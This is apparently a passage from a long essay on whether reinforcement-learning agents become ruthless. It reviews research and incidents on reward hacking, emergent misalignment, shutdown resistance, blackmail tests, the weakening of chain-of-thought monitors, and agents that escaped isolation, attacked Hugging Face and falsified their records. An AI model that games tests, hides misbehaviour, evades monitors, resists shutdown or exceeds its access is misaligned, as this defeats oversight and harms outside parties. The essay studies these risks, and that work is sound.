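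RLHF then favours some of these patterns over others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 patterns in a pretrained model, 57 are reliably kind, 3 are kind only until betrayal would be advantageous, and 40 are rude or incoherent. Raters can weed out the 40, but they can't tell the 3 from the 57, so the ratio between those two groups stays at 95 to 5. Byrnes illustrates the same point with a series of pie charts. In his account, safety training removes the openly bad patterns, while the favourable ratio comes from the people who wrote the training text.

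An RL agent that watches people learns only facts about them, as in Byrnes's example of the man queuing for ice cream. Understanding people well doesn't change this. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets want so they can kill them. Byrnes says psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others only made them better at pretending to care.

### How much of the ability comes from people

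Byrnes estimates that 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation. He supports this with a "somewhat-made-up" example of a model that has to produce a difficult mathematical proof. The last column converts his figures into bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
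| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RLHF | 1% | 3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 5 |

Pretraining supplies about 95% of the total, slightly less than Byrnes's 99%, but this still supports his point. The result depends heavily on a random network's chance of success, which nobody has measured. If that chance were 10⁻²⁰, pretraining's share would fall to 87%. The result also depends on counting in bits, since RLVR accounts for 29 of the final 30 percentage points. Bits are more useful for explaining why the model writes a proof rather than gibberish, and percentage points for explaining why anyone would pay for it.

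Byrnes also argues that reinforcement learning changes these models relatively little after pretraining. RLHF takes far less computation than pretraining, and developers often penalise the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state. RLVR takes more computation than RLHF, but he believes that most of it goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the weights. He also cites several studies that suggest RLVR adds relatively little. He wrote this in June 2025 and said that people should worry more about deception if RLVR grew enough to change the models substantially.

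Even a few bits could change a model's character, though. In the example, RLVR multiplies the chance of a correct proof by 30. Suppose it also multiplied the odds of cheating by 30. A model that had cheated in 1% of its attempts would then cheat in about 23% of them. So imitation could supply nearly all of a model's ability without determining how the model uses it.

Developers also have a practical reason to keep RLHF gentle. If they push a language model too hard towards a high score from the network that imitates human raters, it learns to produce nonsense that the network scores highly, and might print the word "bean" over and over. Gentle training keeps the model useful and close to its human starting point. It would not make an experiential agent competent if the agent started from random behaviour, so that agent's training has to be strong enough to build every skill from nothing.

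### Is a predictor an imitator?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, rejects the idea that language models imitate people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow. Similarly, anyone can make up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", but it would take an extraordinary mind to hear the first three and give "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next.

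Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress. To play a man who makes mistakes, she must know which mistakes he would make, but she need not be prone to them herself. By the same reasoning, an actress who plays a kind man need not be kind. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking like people, since the task they train on is different from being a person, and harder.

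Byrnes replies that the comparison relies on how people predict. An actress expects her character to say something and then decides whether to say it, but a pretrained model doesn't have that second step. He had similarly argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that a language model's source code doesn't distinguish between expecting the next token to be "a" and wanting it to be "a", although he allowed that some such distinction might emerge during training.

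Several people who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that prediction continues to reward skill beyond the human level. One objected that training a system to predict need not produce a system that aims to predict, just as Turner argues that an agent trained with reward need not pursue reward. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that a person is a predictor of what they will see or hear next, at the same level that a language model is a next-token predictor.

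This objection also weakens Byrnes's case, because if the training task doesn't determine what goes on inside a model, training on mostly decent text doesn't either. Byrnes concedes that language models don't always generalise as people would. Users can get around their rules with strange prompts, and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to expect that pretrained models can exceed the people they learn from, but he doesn't show that there is an actress with aims of her own, and it isn't obvious how pretraining would produce one.

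### People learn from reward too

Byrnes himself says that human brains run RL and have nothing like pretraining, yet most people aren't ruthless. He addresses this apparent counterexample in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. He again credits the social drives that he thinks evolution built into the brain's reward function. He estimates that the drives behind compassion would take perhaps hundreds of lines of code.

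One alternative is that people become kind through upbringing. In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that parents and societies shape children with role models, rewards and punishments, and that these methods are crude but work strikingly well. Byrnes accepts that severe neglect or lead poisoning can ruin a child, but otherwise he thinks crediting parents with their children's kindness is almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts.

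Pope and Belrose also stress that innate human drives are fairly simple. Byrnes answers that a simple solution still has to be found, and that RLHF doesn't find it because raters express adult preferences. An adult's sense of humour, for instance, is very different from the innate brain mechanism that makes people laugh.

One could also resist Byrnes's answer by doubting that people are kind at all. One commenter on the 2026 dialogue pointed to a long history of cruelty for convenience or fun. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is snowed in with her dying daughter and nobody will ever learn what she does. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, go and wash the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in Alice's position would comfort her. The commenter agreed that parental love is real, but observed that many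 people abandon their elderly parents. The two positions are compatible, because Byrnes claims only that people care about some others for their own sake. He agrees that an AI that cared so selectively could still be callous towards humanity.

Another commenter thought that social pressure explains human kindness, and that developers could reproduce that pressure. The commenter argued that someone who only pretended to love their friends would do badly in the long run, because people read each other well and the best way to seem committed is to be committed, and that developers can examine an AI much more closely than a person can examine a friend. Byrnes doubts that pretending is so difficult. People switch easily between talking about a television character and the actor, and he thinks lying is a strain mainly for people who dislike it. He also points out that evolution selected among reward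 functions, whereas RL developers normally write one and train an agent on it.

Developers could copy evolution by trying many reward functions and keeping those that produced trustworthy agents. But they would need a test for trustworthiness, and the search would select for reward functions whose agents passed the test, whether or not those agents were trustworthy.

The human case shows that a system that learns from reward can care about others, but not how much of that care comes from drives, upbringing, or living among equals who can retaliate. Byrnes admits that such care may require a human body and a childhood in a human community at human speed, which developers could not realistically provide. Silver and Sutton's example of a dog that learns entirely from its own experience has the same problem. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, so a puppy starts with drives that suit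 life with people. An agent with a reward based on heart rate and steps would not start with those drives.

### What developers can see and change

Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their optimism rests mainly on developers' access to the systems they build. Developers can see every weight in a neural network and change them all at once by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that improves the network's results. Nobody can do either with all the connections in a living brain. If an AI were secretly planning to kill you, Pope and Belrose argue, gradient descent would turn the circuitry behind the plot into something that improved performance. Developers also control everything the AI perceives and can repeat an experiment as often as they like from the same starting state.

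*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a model's weights is very different from understanding them, and that interpretability research is slow. Byrnes makes the same point by comparing language models with aircraft. If an aircraft tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably soon explain why, but it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana".

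Byrnes thinks the case for control is even weaker when an agent learns by planning and acting. Someone lying in bed can work out something new about string theory without any outside input, so controlling what an agent perceives doesn't fully control what it learns. People also keep secret desires for years without the brain erasing them. He guesses this is because temporal difference learning edits desires more crudely than gradient descent edits a language model. As with any unintended goal, training corrects a secret plan only if the plan reduces the agent's reward, and a plan to wait for the right moment may hardly reduce it.

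Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay if powerful AI is trained very differently from today's language models. Belrose refused, arguing that the essay's arguments hold for almost any AI that developers align by directly adjusting its weights. She is right that this access doesn't depend on imitation, and Silver's company will be able to read and edit every number in its agent.

But developers also need to know what their edits should aim for. With a language model, they can draw on a large record of human conduct, and the model already has some representation of what people mean by honesty. An agent that was never trained on human text might have no such concept to strengthen. Developers would then have to build it using the reward function and whatever examples they could collect, and they would again face the problem of rewarding only what people can see.

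### Reasoning that people can read

Language models write out their reasoning in human language because they learned to in pretraining, so a person or another model can read the chain of thought and flag any plan to cheat. In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Gizmodo reported that the coauthors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues.

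Within about a year, OpenAI had released a model that bore out the warning, GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out in September 2026. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an overseer can judge what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most lengths of output.

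OpenAI concluded in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them, so it doesn't show that the model tends to do this on its own. The researchers saw no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can evidently become both harder to read and better behaved, but its developers then have less evidence that the good behaviour is genuine.

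The design of the network may also affect how much of a model's reasoning a monitor can read. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. This lets the model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that don't appear in its text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

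Language models may therefore gradually lose readable reasoning, whereas an agent without pretraining would never have it. Developers could reward such an agent for describing its plans in English. But monitoring works best when a model needs to reason in words to solve the problem, which may be why Astra's evasion seems limited to easier tasks. An agent that didn't plan in human language would need its English reports only to satisfy whoever read them.

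### Testing a system that keeps changing

The agent that cut down its trees showed how a system that keeps learning can change after an inspection. Developers could try to prevent this by switching off learning once the agent is in use, but in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes explains that this would defeat the purpose, because solving a hard problem involves learning. When a person spends ten minutes on a hard scientific question, what their brain learns in the first five minutes is part of what it thinks with in the next five. A language model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so testers can put the same question to the same system a thousand times. An agent that learns as a person does is slightly different after every attempt. Byrnes says that even letting it read the morning newspaper would call the earlier test results into question.

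Belrose answers that developers could test the learning too, by letting copies of the agent learn in different environments and seeing how they turn out. She adds that unstable learning also harms an agent's abilities, so anyone who expects it to harm alignment more, without developers noticing, needs a specific argument. Her proposal seems sensible, and developers could save a copy of the agent and repeat its learning from the same point, which isn't possible with a person.

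However, such tests can cover only a limited period. A month of trial learning gives little evidence of how an agent will behave in its third year of use, and testing it for the full three years takes three years unless the developers can speed up the process in simulation. Copies of an agent also become different as they learn from different users. If 10,000 users each have a health agent that learns from them, there will be 10,000 different agents after a year. If ten of those have become manipulative, a tester who examines 100 agents at random has about a 90% chance of missing all ten.

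Supervision during use has a related problem. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy and organisation of a start-up, while a weaker but trusted AI checks one in every thousand of its decisions. Each decision draws on six months of knowledge that the supervisor lacks, so Byrnes thinks the supervisor would have to redo most of the project to judge even one. If the supervisor learned alongside the first AI, it would change too, and its developers would have to ask whether they could still trust it.

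Byrnes probably overstates this. Auditors check companies they could not run, because they can recognise a forged invoice without understanding the strategy behind it. A supervisor could catch theft or unauthorised copying in the same way, but would be much less able to catch a decision that is harmful only because of what else the agent is planning. Neither Byrnes nor Belrose measures how quickly a safety test goes out of date, though developers could start measuring this with weak agents.

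### A language model with years of experience

Developers could combine imitation and experience by starting with a language model, with its human norms and readable reasoning, and letting it learn from the world for years. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* allows for this, although Sutton wants to start without human text, as does Silver's company. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the combination is likely. Commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, he discussed a possible return to systems like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to plan in games without being given the rules. He expects such systems to use language models as components, and many current safety techniques to carry over.

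Another commenter expected developers to add RL, memory and continual learning to language models step by step, which would give them intermediate systems to practise alignment on before the most dangerous abilities arrived. He was still frightened of the last step, when developers combine all the pieces for the first time.

Byrnes doubts that the human starting point would last, and he explains why with a thought experiment in a reply to comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world and left there for the equivalent of thousands of years. Between 30,000 BC and today, people invented writing, mathematics and industry without anyone supplying them with training data. Byrnes asks what the models would need to make comparable progress before somebody opened the box.

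Language models might keep their discoveries as notes in a very long context window, but Byrnes thinks this would fail. Suppose a model's training ended before anyone had invented linear algebra, and its notes were its only source on matrices, determinants and eigenvectors. He expects that the model couldn't use so many new, interlocking ideas well enough to build on them. Similarly, he argues that a series of competent adults who each had one hour to read and add to their predecessors' notes would never invent linear algebra, because it takes longer than an hour to develop an intuition for the ideas so far.

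The models would therefore have to store new knowledge in their weights, and they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, they would train themselves on their own mistakes, grow more confident in them, and make further mistakes based on them. Byrnes argues that only a standard based on results could prevent this over the long run. Over the centuries, more and more of what the models knew and did would come from that standard, and the influence of human text would fade. He concludes that the box would either have to contain ruthless agents from the start or produce them along the way.

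Suppose that each year of experience changes a model's weights a tenth as much as pretraining did. Human text would then account for half of the total change after ten years, and for 1% after about a thousand. The human share could shrink much faster than this, because it depends on how much the system learns, and a machine can learn a great deal in a short time. AlphaProof's own proofs came to outnumber the human ones it had started from by about a thousand to one. But human text may have more influence than its share of the data suggests, since early lessons may shape how a system interprets all the later ones.

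One commenter relied on this last possibility. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and this often strengthens those values. An AI that began with a good character could also check whether what it was learning still fitted that character. But it would be using its character to judge its character, so a small error could pass the check, become part of the standard, and make the next error easier to miss, just as Byrnes says of false beliefs. If he is right about people, their social drives give them some protection against this, because those drives stay in place whatever they learn. A language model's values are all learned, so further learning can change any of them.

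The same commenter suggested that developers could keep training the AI's character for as long as it learned. If one update in ten trained character, that share would stay at 10% however long the AI ran. He thought AIs would more likely than not stay nice with this training, though he was less sure about superintelligence. This seems to be the most practical proposal for a hybrid system. People, or AIs they trusted, would still need to say what good character requires in fields that didn't exist when the AI began learning, and the character training would have to counteract any bad effects of the other nine updates.

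Another objection is that humans have made all their discoveries without becoming ruthless, so a model that imitated people well enough should be able to do the same. Byrnes answers with an imaginary student called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he is after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the way Joe changes over the month. He argues that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand such students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody has yet invented. The commenter thought this showed only that current models are poor imitators, not that imitation has a limit. Byrnes offers no experiment to settle the question, but a model that founded a new field by imitation alone would refute him.

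Byrnes has also described results that would challenge his wider view. He would definitely feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, trained a model from a random start with RLVR alone, and got something that wasn't ruthless. He would probably feel confused if RLVR turned a model's chain of thought into strings that no one could recognise as any language, and the model stayed decent. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but it is still recognisable as language. Silver's company plans something close to the first experiment, with a simulated world in place of automatically checked answers. If its agent became highly capable and still treated people well when it had nothing to gain, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view.

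## Do language models behave worse as they get more reinforcement learning?

Nobody has built a powerful agent that learned everything from its own experience, so the nearest evidence comes from language models. In 2023, developers used RL mainly to make chatbots more helpful and polite. They now also use it to train models to write software and work on a problem for hours. If RL makes systems ruthless, as Byrnes expects, these models should have begun to show it.

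Language models have, to some extent, behaved worse as they have received more reinforcement learning (RL). Models trained with RL have cheated on tests and kept working when they were supposed to shut down, and in July 2026 a group of them attacked another company to find out how a test was scored. But the evidence links bad behaviour more closely to what the RL rewarded than to how much RL a model received, and some of the newest models behave better than their predecessors.

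### How much reinforcement learning adds

These models are a useful test only if RL has changed them substantially. Byrnes thought in June 2025 that it hadn't. A month later, xAI launched its model Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that the company had used about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. Companies seldom publish this split, but RL probably added only about 1% to the computation used to train OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

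Ability rises much more slowly than computation. In OpenAI's charts for o1, roughly a hundred times as much RL raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Using a hundred times as much computation to answer the questions raised it more, from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, RL would need about 10,000 times as much computation to produce the same rise. Scaling up RL also becomes more expensive as its share of the total cost grows. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total bill, but when the two cost the same, it multiplies the bill by 5.5.

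Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after RLVR. They gave each model many attempts at the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models, which hadn't had this training, overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

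An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The columns for the two problems give the chance of success on one attempt.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| After RL | 60% | 0.01% | 30% | 51% |

RL has made the model far better at problem A, but the model now almost never produces the reasoning that solves problem B. Yue and colleagues also read some of the answers to rule out lucky guesses. On 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in one school mathematics test, it had reasoned correctly at least once. They concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the models used after RL, and that RL made it more frequent.

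*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that RL can take a model beyond what its base model can do when developers arrange the training as a curriculum. Yue and colleagues didn't rule this out. They blamed current methods and called for longer training and more interaction with an environment. They also studied models that are small by 2026 standards. And it is somewhat artificial to credit a model with an ability it shows once in a hundred attempts, because a user usually can't tell which attempt is right.

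If RL mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent, it can also make bad habits more frequent. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a task that measures both whether a model passes the tests and whether its mathematics is correct. They first trained models to imitate worked solutions. When as little as 1% of those solutions involved cheating, the models learned to cheat, and later RL amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task.

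### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that cheats only on coding tests is mostly a problem for its developer, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that such cheating can lead to broader misbehaviour. They used RL to train models on coding tasks with loopholes. The models that learned to exploit the loopholes went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

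In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to pass anyway, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program. The researchers trained the model for only 24 steps and repeated the training five times. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end.

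They then tested the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it worked for a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor also probed it in conversation. Misbehaviour on these tests rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to.

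This suggests that the cheating, rather than RL itself, made the models behave worse. However, honest programs failed the faulty tests, so a model that never cheated probably earned little reward, and RL may hardly have changed it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. In Jose and Stastny's version, the instructions included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its scores on the other tests stayed very close to those of models that had never cheated. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to cheat against its developers' wishes also learns to defy them more generally, while a model trained to cheat with permission does not.

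The remedy may not always work. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears in particular contexts.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance, in case a developer couldn't control its later training. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

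Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and being bad. They had more success creating a new link. When they trained models on documents that connected reward hacking with certain ethical views, the models that learned to cheat also adopted those views. Apparently, developers can more easily teach a model something new about cheating than undo what it has already learned.

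### Shutdown tests, cheating and an attack on another company

In a widely discussed experiment, Schlatter and colleagues directly tested whether thirteen leading models would resist shutdown. They gave each model a list of mathematics problems and arranged to shut it down before it finished. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

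It is less clear why they resisted. A model told to finish a list and also to allow a shutdown has conflicting instructions, and may simply prioritise the list. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda have argued that this kind of ambiguity explains the behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the experiment gives some evidence that leading models sometimes resist shutdown. But it notes that the models did no significant harm by carrying on, and that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The three most resistant models were reasoning models that had received a lot of RL, so the experiment can't separate the effect of RL from that of ability.

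The evidence of cheating is stronger. In June 2026 the testing organisation METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR expresses this as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. This use of the term is unrelated to discounting future rewards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

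METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the task forbade, for instance to get information about hidden tests. Its measured ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
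|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's ability. It also noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate may partly reflect the test.

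A month later, cheating on a test led to a real attack. OpenAI was running a benchmark of hacking ability on many copies of Sol and a more persistent internal model. The copies were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents wrote to each other and in their chains of thought.

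Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

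The agents' behaviour matches part of the argument for instrumental convergence. None of their tasks called for allies or access to another company's computers, but the agents sought both because they expected them to help their scores. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people.

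Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit simple reward-seeking, though. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't normally do. But agents recruiting volunteers often chose ones that had little to lose, because they were near the end of their run or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agents also seemed generally inclined to help their peers. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the message board for some time joined in.

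The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to read the enormous records. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so RL could have reinforced such cooperation before the attack, but this hasn't been established.

### Newer models that behave better

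Later models behaved better on one well-known test, whereas they should have behaved worse if RL made models steadily worse. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an experiment in which models working for fictional companies faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. After Anthropic changed its training, several later models never did so in the original test.

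Anthropic warned that knowing about the test might have influenced the newer models, and that the result didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Later simulations revealed other faults. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. The researchers had chosen scenarios likely to reveal failures and ran each model only 20 times, so these figures don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

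Anthropic's newest models also do well on broader tests. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated situations. It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given or take actions that were hard to reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

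In August, however, the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating is also a judgement about harm, which depends partly on a model's capabilities and whether safeguards would stop it, so a model could behave worse than its predecessor and still present a low risk.

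Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and has gone unnoticed. Part of the support is a weaker claim, that training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The rest comes from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, and tests of the current models. Several moderately strong reasons can justify a confident conclusion if they are independent. But if models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the experience with earlier models and the tests of current ones become less reliable. The report lists this possibility among its limitations, along with a sudden change in behaviour as models get larger.

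METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning Anthropic's methodology but agreeing that the risk is low. The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's report. They say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk was still low for Anthropic's next release, in November.

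Good scores are also hard to interpret because a model could be hiding its misbehaviour better. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol cheated, since a company that notices open cheating will probably notice more serious problems too. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train on the chain of thought, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions. An improvement in scores may still be real, but repeating the same tests isn't enough to show that it is.

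Other evidence suggests that developers can fix many faults once they know how to measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. The agents worked in groups of five, tried methods that took about half an hour to run, and shared the results. For every fault, the best method reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, training on about 2,400 examples brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the finished model's scores on the ten faults.

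Most of the models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, although the agents also reduced all ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion. The method needs good tests for the fault being reduced. When the agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others had concealed that they were breaking the rules.

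These results count against the idea that RL makes misbehaviour inevitable, since developers can train against the faults they find. They provide much less evidence about faults that appear only when a model thinks nobody can detect them.

### What explains the misbehaviour

The amount of RL is only one possible cause of worse behavior. The best evidence for it is the experiment on o3 by Højmark and colleagues, which followed the same model through a single RL run that included no safety training. The model became much more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. But it was presumably also becoming more capable, and the experiment doesn't show whether RL with perfectly designed tasks would have had the same effect.

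A more capable model can cheat more often without being more inclined to cheat. Suppose a model and its more capable successor both exploit every loophole they find. The first model will look fairly honest if it finds loopholes in only 2% of its tasks, but a successor that finds them in 30% will cheat fifteen times as often. This could explain some of Sol's record. Greater ability can't fully explain how models behave, though, because Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 but does better on Anthropic's audit.

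Faulty environments are another cause and have contributed to several of the worst incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

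Mowshowitz relays a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin says the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The error is a partial excuse, since an attack on a simulated company harms nobody. The excuse is weaker for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they recognised that they were going beyond their task. An honest attempt at an impossible task will fail, but an agent can report that the task is impossible instead of attacking a company to get round it.

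Finally, a model might be acting out a role it learned from human text. The blackmail test gives an AI a set of office emails in which it faces replacement, and a model trained on many thrillers may recognise how such a story usually continues. Emergent misalignment may involve something similar. Inoculation prompting changes what cheating means without stopping the cheating, and this is apparently enough to change how the model behaves elsewhere. Jose and Stastny also cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found features inside models that represent a misaligned character and control emergent misalignment. Role-play is not a reassuring explanation, though, because a model that plays a villain while connected to real computers can do real damage.

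These causes can also work together. A flawed task makes cheating possible, a capable model finds a way to cheat, RL rewards the model for using it, and the model's knowledge of human stories affects what else it learns from the experience.

### What a controlled comparison would need

To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. They could give some copies of one base model a little RL and others a lot, with half the copies in each group training on sound tasks and half on tasks with loopholes. If behaviour got worse with more training even on sound tasks, RL itself would be the likely cause. If it got worse only on tasks with loopholes, the cause would be the tasks.

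The experiment would need to control separately for ability, because more RL usually makes a model more capable. Researchers could raise some copies to the same level through distillation, which trains them to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation could extend what a model can do. If the distilled copies were as capable as the RL-trained ones but cheated less, greater ability could not explain the difference. To test the effect of human stories, researchers could repeat the experiment with a base model whose pretraining text left out discussions of reward hacking and misbehaving AI, though pretraining a second model would be expensive.

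The researchers would also need about 2,300 trials in each group to tell a misbehaviour rate of 1% from one of 2% at the usual statistical standards. Each group's trials would have to come from several training runs, because one run might turn out differently from another. Jose and Stastny's unprotected cheaters differed noticeably from each other even though they were trained the same way. The models would also need to be tested in situations that they can't easily recognise as tests.

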